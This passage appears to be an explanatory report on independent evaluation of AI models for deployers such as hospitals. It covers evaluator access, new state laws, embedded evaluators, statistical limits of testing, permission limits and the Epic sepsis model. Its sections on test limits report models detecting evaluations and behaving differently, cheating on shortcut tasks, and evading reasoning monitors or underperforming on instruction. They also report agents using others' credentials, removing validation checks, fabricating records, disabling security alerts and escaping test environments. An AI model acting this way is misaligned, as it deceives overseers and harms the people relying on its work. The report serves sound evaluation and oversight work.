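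Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for every level, in line with the EU code of practice. Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is too little time to meet AL1. In a period that short, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with tools they already have, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

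Developers have some reason to limit access. An evaluator that works for several companies could carry secrets between them, and the developer's staff have to supervise the visit. A long test also has a drawback for deployers, because the developer may change the model during the test and then release a version different from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the risk at AL2, which they consider within reach of frontier companies now.

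A system card that names an outside evaluator should also say which version of the model the evaluator tested, what access it had and how many days it spent testing. Without these details, a hospital deciding whether to use the model can't tell a thorough investigation from a few days of prompting.

### Findings with stated limits

Kalkar and colleagues want verification to produce findings that deployers can use. Their subject is the independent verification organisation, or IVO, a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. Every finding would come with a boundary, which records:

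- the version, its components and the other systems it connects to
- the permitted and excluded uses
- the users, the people affected and who makes the final decision
- the data and tools that influence the result
- the safeguards that the finding covers
- anything the evaluator left out.

An outside reviewer's finding covers only the model version and workplace that were reviewed. A new version needs a new review, and the finding may not hold in a workplace with different patients, procedures or laws.

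Suppose an IVO tests an AI scribe in a heart clinic where everybody speaks English. A second heart clinic that runs the same version in the same way could probably adopt most of the finding after comparing the two settings, but a children's ward that relies on interpreters could not. The word "automatically" leaves a deployer free to argue that a finding transfers, provided it does the comparison.

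Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. If every outside finding became outdated with each release, a small deployer might never have a current one. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. Findings based on process evidence could then remain valid through several releases.

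Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to decide. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding the relevant records.

They accept that a developer's internal testing, or proof that it meets existing industry rules, is sometimes enough. They would have lawmakers decide when it isn't, based on how severe and reversible the harm could be, whether the system handles sensitive data or acts on its own, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether those people can challenge a decision. Lawmakers would also consider whether existing oversight can already assess the system.

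By these criteria, a hospital could rely on the developer's tests for a tool that drafts staff newsletters. The overnight referral agent is a strong candidate for an outside check, because it handles medical records without supervision and a lost referral could delay treatment. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the four researchers, runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, so conceding that some uses don't need an evaluator goes against her commercial interest.

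### What the new state laws will produce

California passed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an IVO by demonstrating its expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any developer or deployer to obtain an evaluation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The laws should help a hospital find a qualified evaluator, but the hospital will get no findings from them unless somebody commissions an evaluation.

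Illinois went further in July with SB 315. Kalkar and colleagues report that, starting in 2028, large frontier developers must have a yearly audit by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the duty as an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that covers catastrophic risks. The audit therefore mainly checks whether the developer follows the rules, including its own. It should make the developer's written commitments more believable, but it can't make a vague commitment precise, and it won't deal with errors in clinical notes.

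Connecticut's pilot programme, which became law in May, may suit deployers better. The state can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems, not just the models inside them, against standards it sets. A company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil case. This gives integrators a reason to volunteer, but also to look for a lenient assessor.

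Deployers can't count on seeing the results. In their account of these laws, Kalkar and colleagues mention no right for customers to read an audit. Under their proposal, the assessed company and the body overseeing IVOs would get the full report. A deployer would get the findings relevant to its use, without the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a short statement of the result, its boundary and its limitations. Until a law requires something similar, a hospital has to ask for the report in its contract.

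### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a model through an API. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, documents and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

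Two small pilots had already shown that the method works. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers discovered an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

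OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

A deployer can reasonably conclude that OpenAI let outsiders look for faults and that they found serious ones, but the deployer has only OpenAI's word for the repairs. The pilot also concerned agents that OpenAI uses internally, so it provides little evidence about a hospital's referral agent.

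On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will spend four months, with a team of six, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
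- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, which in January Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator doing at AL3 depth with a closed model.

Transluce's work may turn out to be the most useful to deployers because it examines the kind of test that system cards report. However, Transluce may not tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

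The terms on publication are better than in the summer. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish information learned only from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

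thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators stay for a limited time, cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Amodei had named this as a main reason for having embedded evaluators. A deployer that wants to know whether OpenAI's release procedure works in practice will have to look elsewhere for now.

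Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up. He has a point about coverage. A small team can still establish that a particular fault exists, but if it reports nothing about another part of the company, that is very weak evidence that the part has no faults.

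Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text and say whether any redaction was material, and the developer would then say publicly which recommendations it meant to adopt. If developers accepted these terms, their customers would have a current report to read. The assessments would still focus on how developers use AI internally.

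### Who pays and who controls the report

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture is also a major business partner of Anthropic. When they expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

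None of this proves that Faculty will be lenient, but to a deployer, a favourable report from a lenient evaluator looks the same as one from a fair evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. They propose a common fund, which does not yet exist, that AI companies would have to pay into. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator.

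Control over publication can matter as much as payment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both companies dispute at least part of this. OpenAI says it does not want approval over the full text and only removes confidential information. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. A deployer should give less weight to a report that needed the developer's approval, particularly when it is entirely favourable.

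Evaluators also depend on being invited back. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI over three visits totalling six days, instead of the single two-day visit originally planned. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stand by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters reports that they also admitted weighing the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The admission is useful to readers because few evaluators describe such pressure in print.

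### How US agencies share one security assessment

US government agencies already reuse outside assessments when they buy cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, an independent assessor tests a cloud service against a standard set of security controls. Agencies can then read and reuse the evidence. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate, so the second agency to buy a service does not have to start again. Each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own purposes and remains responsible for its own settings, such as who gets an account.

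FedRAMP also has a conflict of interest, because the cloud company usually pays the assessor. But the government sets the controls in advance, and its own staff can examine the evidence behind the result. A hospital that buys an AI product normally has neither protection.

Shared assessments also suit some claims better than others. Encryption works in much the same way for every agency, while an AI scribe's error rate depends on who is speaking and how noisy the room is. An assessment modelled on FedRAMP could work well for a developer's data security, version control and incident handling, but it could only give each hospital a starting point for judging the accuracy of clinical notes.

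### When the test itself was faulty

Even an honest and independent evaluator can run a broken test. A commentary in SC Media, a computer security trade publication, describes a 2026 case at Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. OpenAI had a model tested in an Irregular environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. The exercise included a target whose invented name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website during what was meant to be a simulation.

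Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments run by other companies. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until they were told. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario, fixed the fault and notified those affected. The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause, a previously unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's own test environment.

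Faults like Irregular's can also distort the results. A model with unexpected internet access might find help unavailable in a sealed test and score too high, or waste effort on an unrelated website and score too low. Anyone who had relied on the score would need to know about the fault.

The SC Media commentary proposes that contracts give customers the right to find out whether their tests ran in a defective environment. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, its network settings, the list of targets and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. If the evaluator later found a serious defect in an environment, it would have to notify every customer whose tests had used that environment, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. A customer could also ask the evaluator to check whether any of the customer's past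 runs used the faulty configuration and to report the result.

The duty would cover only serious defects in equipment used in the customer's own tests, which keeps it manageable. It depends on good records, because an evaluator that has deleted its logs can't tell whose tests were affected. This is one contributor's proposal, not an established standard, but it addresses a gap, since ordinary incident clauses apply only to the customer's own engagement.

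The proposal would not notify most deployers directly. Irregular's customer is the developer, so the notice would go to OpenAI or Anthropic, not to a hospital that had read the score in a system card. The hospital would need its supplier to promise to pass on any such notice, say which published results it affects, and explain whether those results are still valid.

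## What testing cannot show about capabilities and failures

An honest, independent evaluator can run its tests in a properly sealed environment and still miss a dangerous ability or a serious fault. The tests may not bring out everything the model can do, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The fault may be too rare to turn up, or the tasks may be too easy or too short to reveal it. Developers, auditors and deployers all face these limits, so a deployer such as a hospital can't overcome them by ordering more tests of the same kind.

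### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A model's score depends partly on how evaluators set up the test. When METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators who skip the preparation could easily mistake a poor setup for a weakness in the model.

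Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 20 questions that ask, in different ways, whether a conversation came from a test, and searched for the combination that worked best with each model. Questions chosen for one model sometimes did little better than guessing with another. An evaluator that reuses last year's prompts on a new model could likewise underestimate its abilities, and the score alone wouldn't reveal the error.

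Good elicitation also takes time that evaluators often don't get, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model after its release has no deadline. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio received four days, compared with the usual standard of 20, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

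Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a deployer can accept a finding that a model has a dangerous ability more readily than a finding that it lacks one. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Sol meets its "Critical" threshold for hacking would hold even if the testers had rushed. If OpenAI had found no such ability, the hospital's IT department would need to know how long the testers had tried and what tools they had used.

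### Models that recognise tests

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a deployer can't avoid the problem by choosing a Chinese developer.

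Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Li and colleagues did not measure whether recognising a test changes behaviour, and other evidence is mixed.

The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task, both in a safety test and in similar real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, but they did so in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

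All six models behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because many misidentified its purpose. Some treated it as an OpenAI test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a text that the model reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will ignore it, and so fail a test of whether it heeds warnings. Runs that made this mistake about the test's purpose succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for runs that identified the purpose correctly.

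Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, at six models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tests.

A smaller experiment found an error in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may still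 fit OpenAI's finding, since the added line gave a hint of what the benchmark measured.

Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

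A deployer therefore can't correct a test score by a fixed amount. The hospital's overnight referral agent might ignore warnings less often than OpenAI's tests suggest, or cheat more often than Anthropic's tests suggest. Making tests more realistic helps for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even simulations built from real conversations.

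### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Evaluators often discover that a model suspects it is being tested when they read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. They can also use the chain of thought to spot an agent planning something it shouldn't do. Both uses depend on the model writing down its suspicions and plans.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include evidence against itself. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately did badly in an evaluation.

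Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI asked for the evasion, so they show what Astra can do when instructed. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but Astra might have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that examine more than the written reasoning.

A system card's statement that "we saw no sign of this in the model's reasoning" is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than about its predecessor. Similarly, the percentages for test recognition are minimums because they are based on written reasoning, and Li and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

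### Failures too rare to appear

A fault that a tester could recognise immediately may still never occur during testing. Take a developer that runs the referral agent through 10,000 independent tests and finds no serious failure. The 3/*n* rule, which also showed how many trials DeepMind's claim would need, puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. At that rate, a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

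(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

The clean result is therefore compatible with up to about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. Nabla's scribe had transcribed an estimated seven million visits by 2024, and 300 failures per million would mean 2,100 failures at that scale.

Testing is likely to miss rarer faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about 70 times in seven million uses. OpenAI has run larger tests than this, including a simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if that simulation had produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 56 in a million. Astra did receive flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, though roughly half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

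The calculation also requires the tests to be representative. If none of the 10,000 test consultations involves an interpreter, the bound doesn't apply to patients who need one.

Repeating a test provides less evidence than running a different one. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because success depended heavily on the task, running 100 referral scenarios 100 times each may be closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000. If 100 independent tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent.

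Developers can deliberately search for rare faults. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for bad behaviour in its models. Infobae reports that, among other failures, the agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that stood in their way, and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings show a deployer that such failures are possible. But as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often such failures occur in real use.

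### Tests that are too easy or too short

A test can distinguish models only while some of them still fail it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has run into this limit. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the agent many tasks and fits a curve relating its success to task length.

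In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took a human eight hours or longer and none took more than 30. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its ability ends, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the results. In March, METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered the estimated task length at which recent models succeed half the time by up to 35 percent, and raised the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time by up to 100 percent. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

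METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour figure for what it can measure is out of date. Measurement is still difficult, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities it studies as "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are still hard for models. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

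A test on which models score near the maximum can mislead deployers who use one model's record to judge another. In the EU code's comparison with a safe reference model, for example, two models that both score 99 percent on a hacking test may look equally capable even though the new one can do much harder tasks. A safety margin allows for uncertain measurements, but it can't reveal a difference that the test is too easy to detect. Microsoft's rule of using only benchmarks on which the best models score below 70 percent guards against this.

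Short tests also miss how errors build up over time. The referral agent works all night, and a mistake at midnight may affect every booking after it. A developer that tests it only on single ten-minute referrals won't see this effect, even if it runs thousands of them.

High scores can also overstate how well a model does ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. In January one of its researchers noted that time horizons, measured with the same method, were 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. A referral agent that has to click through a booking screen could be much less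 reliable than its coding scores suggest, while its ability to attack the hospital's network exceeds what an old hacking benchmark can measure.

The time horizon is also a poor guide to dependability, because it measures the length of tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time, and a hospital would be unlikely to accept an agent that fails that often. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 percent success. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

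### How much a clean test should reassure

A clean test result still has value, which depends on how likely a fault seemed beforehand and how many faults the test would catch. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models like the one the hospital is considering have a certain serious fault and, for simplicity, that every model without the fault passes.

| | Test that catches 80% of faults | Test that catches 20% of faults |
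|---|---|---|
| Faulty models caught | 40 | 10 |
| Faulty models that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Sound models that pass | 950 | 950 |
| Chance that a model that passed is faulty | 10 in 960, about 1% | 40 in 990, about 4% |

The good test cuts the hospital's risk from 5 percent to about 1 percent, while the poor one cuts it only to about 4 percent. Yet the system card would contain the same sentence in either case, "we found no evidence of the fault". A good test can become a poor one if elicitation is weak, the model recognizes that it is being tested, or the tasks are too easy. If a model hid the fault in every test, the detection rate would be zero and the hospital's risk would remain at 5 percent.

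The 5 percent starting figure is an assumption, and reasonable people can disagree about it, particularly for a new kind of model. A hospital that put the chance of the fault at 20 percent would still face a risk of nearly 5 percent after the good test and about 17 percent after the poor one.

The detection rate is easier to investigate. A developer can plant known faults in a model, or instruct the model to misbehave, and count how often its testers notice. OpenAI did roughly this in its monitoring tests on Astra. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the count probably overstates the detection rate, but it is still more useful to a deployer than a claim that the testing was "rigorous". A deployer should ask for this count before giving much weight to a clean result.

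Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting. He also sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. These views are compatible because many different tests can together show that one specific feared behavior is unlikely, while a single score is still weak evidence of how an agent will handle a hospital's referrals.

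### When two checks share a blind spot

A second check makes up for a weak first one only if it catches faults that the first one missed. If a developer's test and an auditor's test each miss 10 percent of faults, and they miss them independently, only 1 percent of faults (10 percent of 10 percent) will escape both. But if both tests miss exactly the same faults, 10 percent will still escape.

Most pairs of tests probably fall somewhere between sharing none of their misses and sharing all of them. If half of each test's misses come from a common blind spot and the rest are independent, the pair misses slightly more than 5 percent of faults, and nearly half of the benefit expected from adding an independent second test is lost. With a 5 percent starting risk of a fault, two clean results leave about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one if the tests are independent, and about 1 in 200 if they share all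 their misses.

Tests share blind spots when they rely on the same environment or the same kind of evidence, even if different organisations run them. Two teams may use the same simulated office, which the model recognises both times, or both may look for misbehaviour in written reasoning that has become less revealing.

The value of the outside review of OpenAI's alignment tests will depend heavily on its method. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting flaws in the marking. If Transluce only reran the tests in the same environments, its results would have the same weaknesses. It could learn much more by comparing the test results with what the models do in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

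Human reviewers can also miss the same problems that software misses. When automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice first suspected the graders were faulty, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. Anyone who checked only the explanations would have passed the solutions. Comparing the referral agent's morning report with the booking system avoids this problem, because the bookings don't depend on what the agent writes about them.

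### Do the deployer's own checks add anything?

A sceptic could object that these limits apply even more to the deployer's own tests. A hospital has less access to the model than the developer, less time than a specialist evaluator, and usually no staff who know how to elicit a model's abilities. If OpenAI can't be sure what Astra will do, the hospital's tests would add paperwork but no useful evidence.

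Even people with exceptional access struggle to interpret what they find. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that researchers at both organizations had doubts about how to interpret the evidence. The project studied the speed of progress rather than faults in a product, but it gives little reason to think that a procurement office would do better.

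A deployer's own tests can show little about dangerous capabilities or very rare failures. A hospital that tested for advanced hacking skills would detect almost nothing, so a clean result would not reduce its risk and might give it false confidence. It also could not run enough cases to rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

The objection is weaker for ordinary failures in the hospital's own work. A local check doesn't have to be better than the developer's to be useful if it catches different faults, such as those involving the hospital's interpreters or its old booking software. Suppose the developer's test found no serious fault, which lowered the chance of one to 1 percent. A local check that catches only 30 percent of the faults the developer missed would lower that chance to about 0.7 percent, a modest gain.

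Observing real use also reduces the problem of models recognizing tests, since the models in OpenAI's study mentioned being tested much less often in real use. However, some models suspected a test even during real work. A hospital that tries out the agent on invented patients may lose this advantage entirely.

### Limiting what the model can do

A deployer can reduce harm without discovering how a model fails. The expected harm from a fault depends on how often it occurs and how much damage it does each time. Testing is mainly about how often faults occur, and often leaves that uncertain, but the deployer controls much of what determines the damage.

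*Permissions* determine which failures can do damage. OpenAI tested Astra for harmful actions in workplace settings, including unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. A referral agent without a payment account can't make an unauthorised payment, even if it misunderstands its instructions, is hijacked or pursues a goal of its own. If its account can create appointments but not delete records, the hospital doesn't need to know everything that might lead the agent to try to delete one.

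In an incident at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Few testers would have thought of that misreading. But an agent without permission to change the alert settings could not have acted on it, and the hospital can decide whether to give an agent that permission without reading any evaluations.

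The limits have to work outside the model. An instruction not to use other accounts works only if the agent follows it, which is in doubt, and OpenAI's auditors caught models using credentials that weren't theirs. The hospital's IT staff should keep other passwords out of the agent's reach and set the booking system to block forbidden actions. They can test the block by logging in as the agent and trying to delete something.

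*Scale* determines how many people a fault affects before somebody notices. At the upper-bound failure rate of 0.03 percent, an agent that handles 50 referrals a night would fail five or six times a year, and one that handles 5,000 a night across a region would fail about 550 times. Starting in one clinic gives staff time to find common faults while few patients depend on the agent. It helps less with rare faults, which may not appear until the service expands, so the agent also needs a nightly limit on referrals that the hospital raises gradually.

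Irreversible actions should have the strictest limits. The agent could prepare referral letters overnight and leave them for staff to send in the morning. It could propose cancelling an appointment but not cancel it. Staff can correct a wrong draft in a few minutes, but a patient who loses a place on a waiting list may not get it back.

Developers use the same approach when they don't yet know enough, restricting what a model can reach before they are certain what it can do. When OpenAI had determined only that Astra "may have" a critical level of hacking ability, it required its strictest security for all work with the model and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new standard.

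These limits have drawbacks and can fail. An agent that can't send letters saves less time, and a tired employee who has approved 200 correct drafts may approve the next one without reading it. A hospital that buys an integrator's finished product may be unable to change its permissions, and would then have to restrict the scale of use or choose another product. A model with strong hacking skills might break through a badly built barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they escaped from a test environment.

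Restricting permissions does little to prevent errors in work the model must be allowed to do. An AI scribe without access to payments or bookings can still wrongly write that a patient denied having black stools. The hospital can hold the note until a clinician signs it, but only someone who compares the note with the consultation will find the mistake.

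## Which checks the deployer must make in its own setting

A deployer that has limited what an AI tool can do still needs evidence that the tool does its permitted work well, and some of that evidence has to come from the deployer's own records, staff and routines.

### Claims that depend on the setting

Suppose a tool that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, catches 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. In a hospital where 7 percent of patients have sepsis, it would give 56 correct warnings and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so more than a third would be right. In a hospital where only 2 percent have it, the tool would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven would be right. The developer's two percentages are accurate in both hospitals, but nurses in the second would probably start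 ignoring the warnings sooner.

Hospital routines also affect the results. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, recommends disregarding its current sepsis model's scores in the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count isn't available yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 percent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan met these conditions, compared with 10 percent at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The share depends partly on how fast a hospital draws and analyses blood, which Epic can't determine from its own tests.

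The deployer must also check whether its staff can use a warning when it arrives. A correct warning does not help if it reaches a nurse who has no time to examine the patient, or a doctor who has already started treatment.

A deployer can tell whether a claim depends on the setting by asking whether it could be true at one hospital and false at another running the same version. If it could, each hospital needs evidence from its own wards, or at least from a very similar hospital.

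### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model turned data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updated the score every 20 minutes. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve shows how many true cases a model catches as it is allowed more false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

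In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there. They found an AUC of 0.63. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations that involved sepsis. It therefore caught only 33 percent of true cases, a measure known as sensitivity.

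The model also raised many false alarms. It sent alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations, about 6,900, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

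A hospital that had accepted Epic's figure would have expected a fairly good model and got a poor one. Singh said that his team and Epic had defined sepsis differently, but he did not accuse Epic of making a mistake in its analysis.

### How the definition changed the result

Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use in different ways. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. So Epic had built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely on clinical signs.

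The timing matters because the model could use the clinicians' actions as clues. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics, the orders go into the record and the score rises. The model then appears to have detected a case that the doctor already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They kept the model and the patients the same and changed only which scores they counted:

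| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

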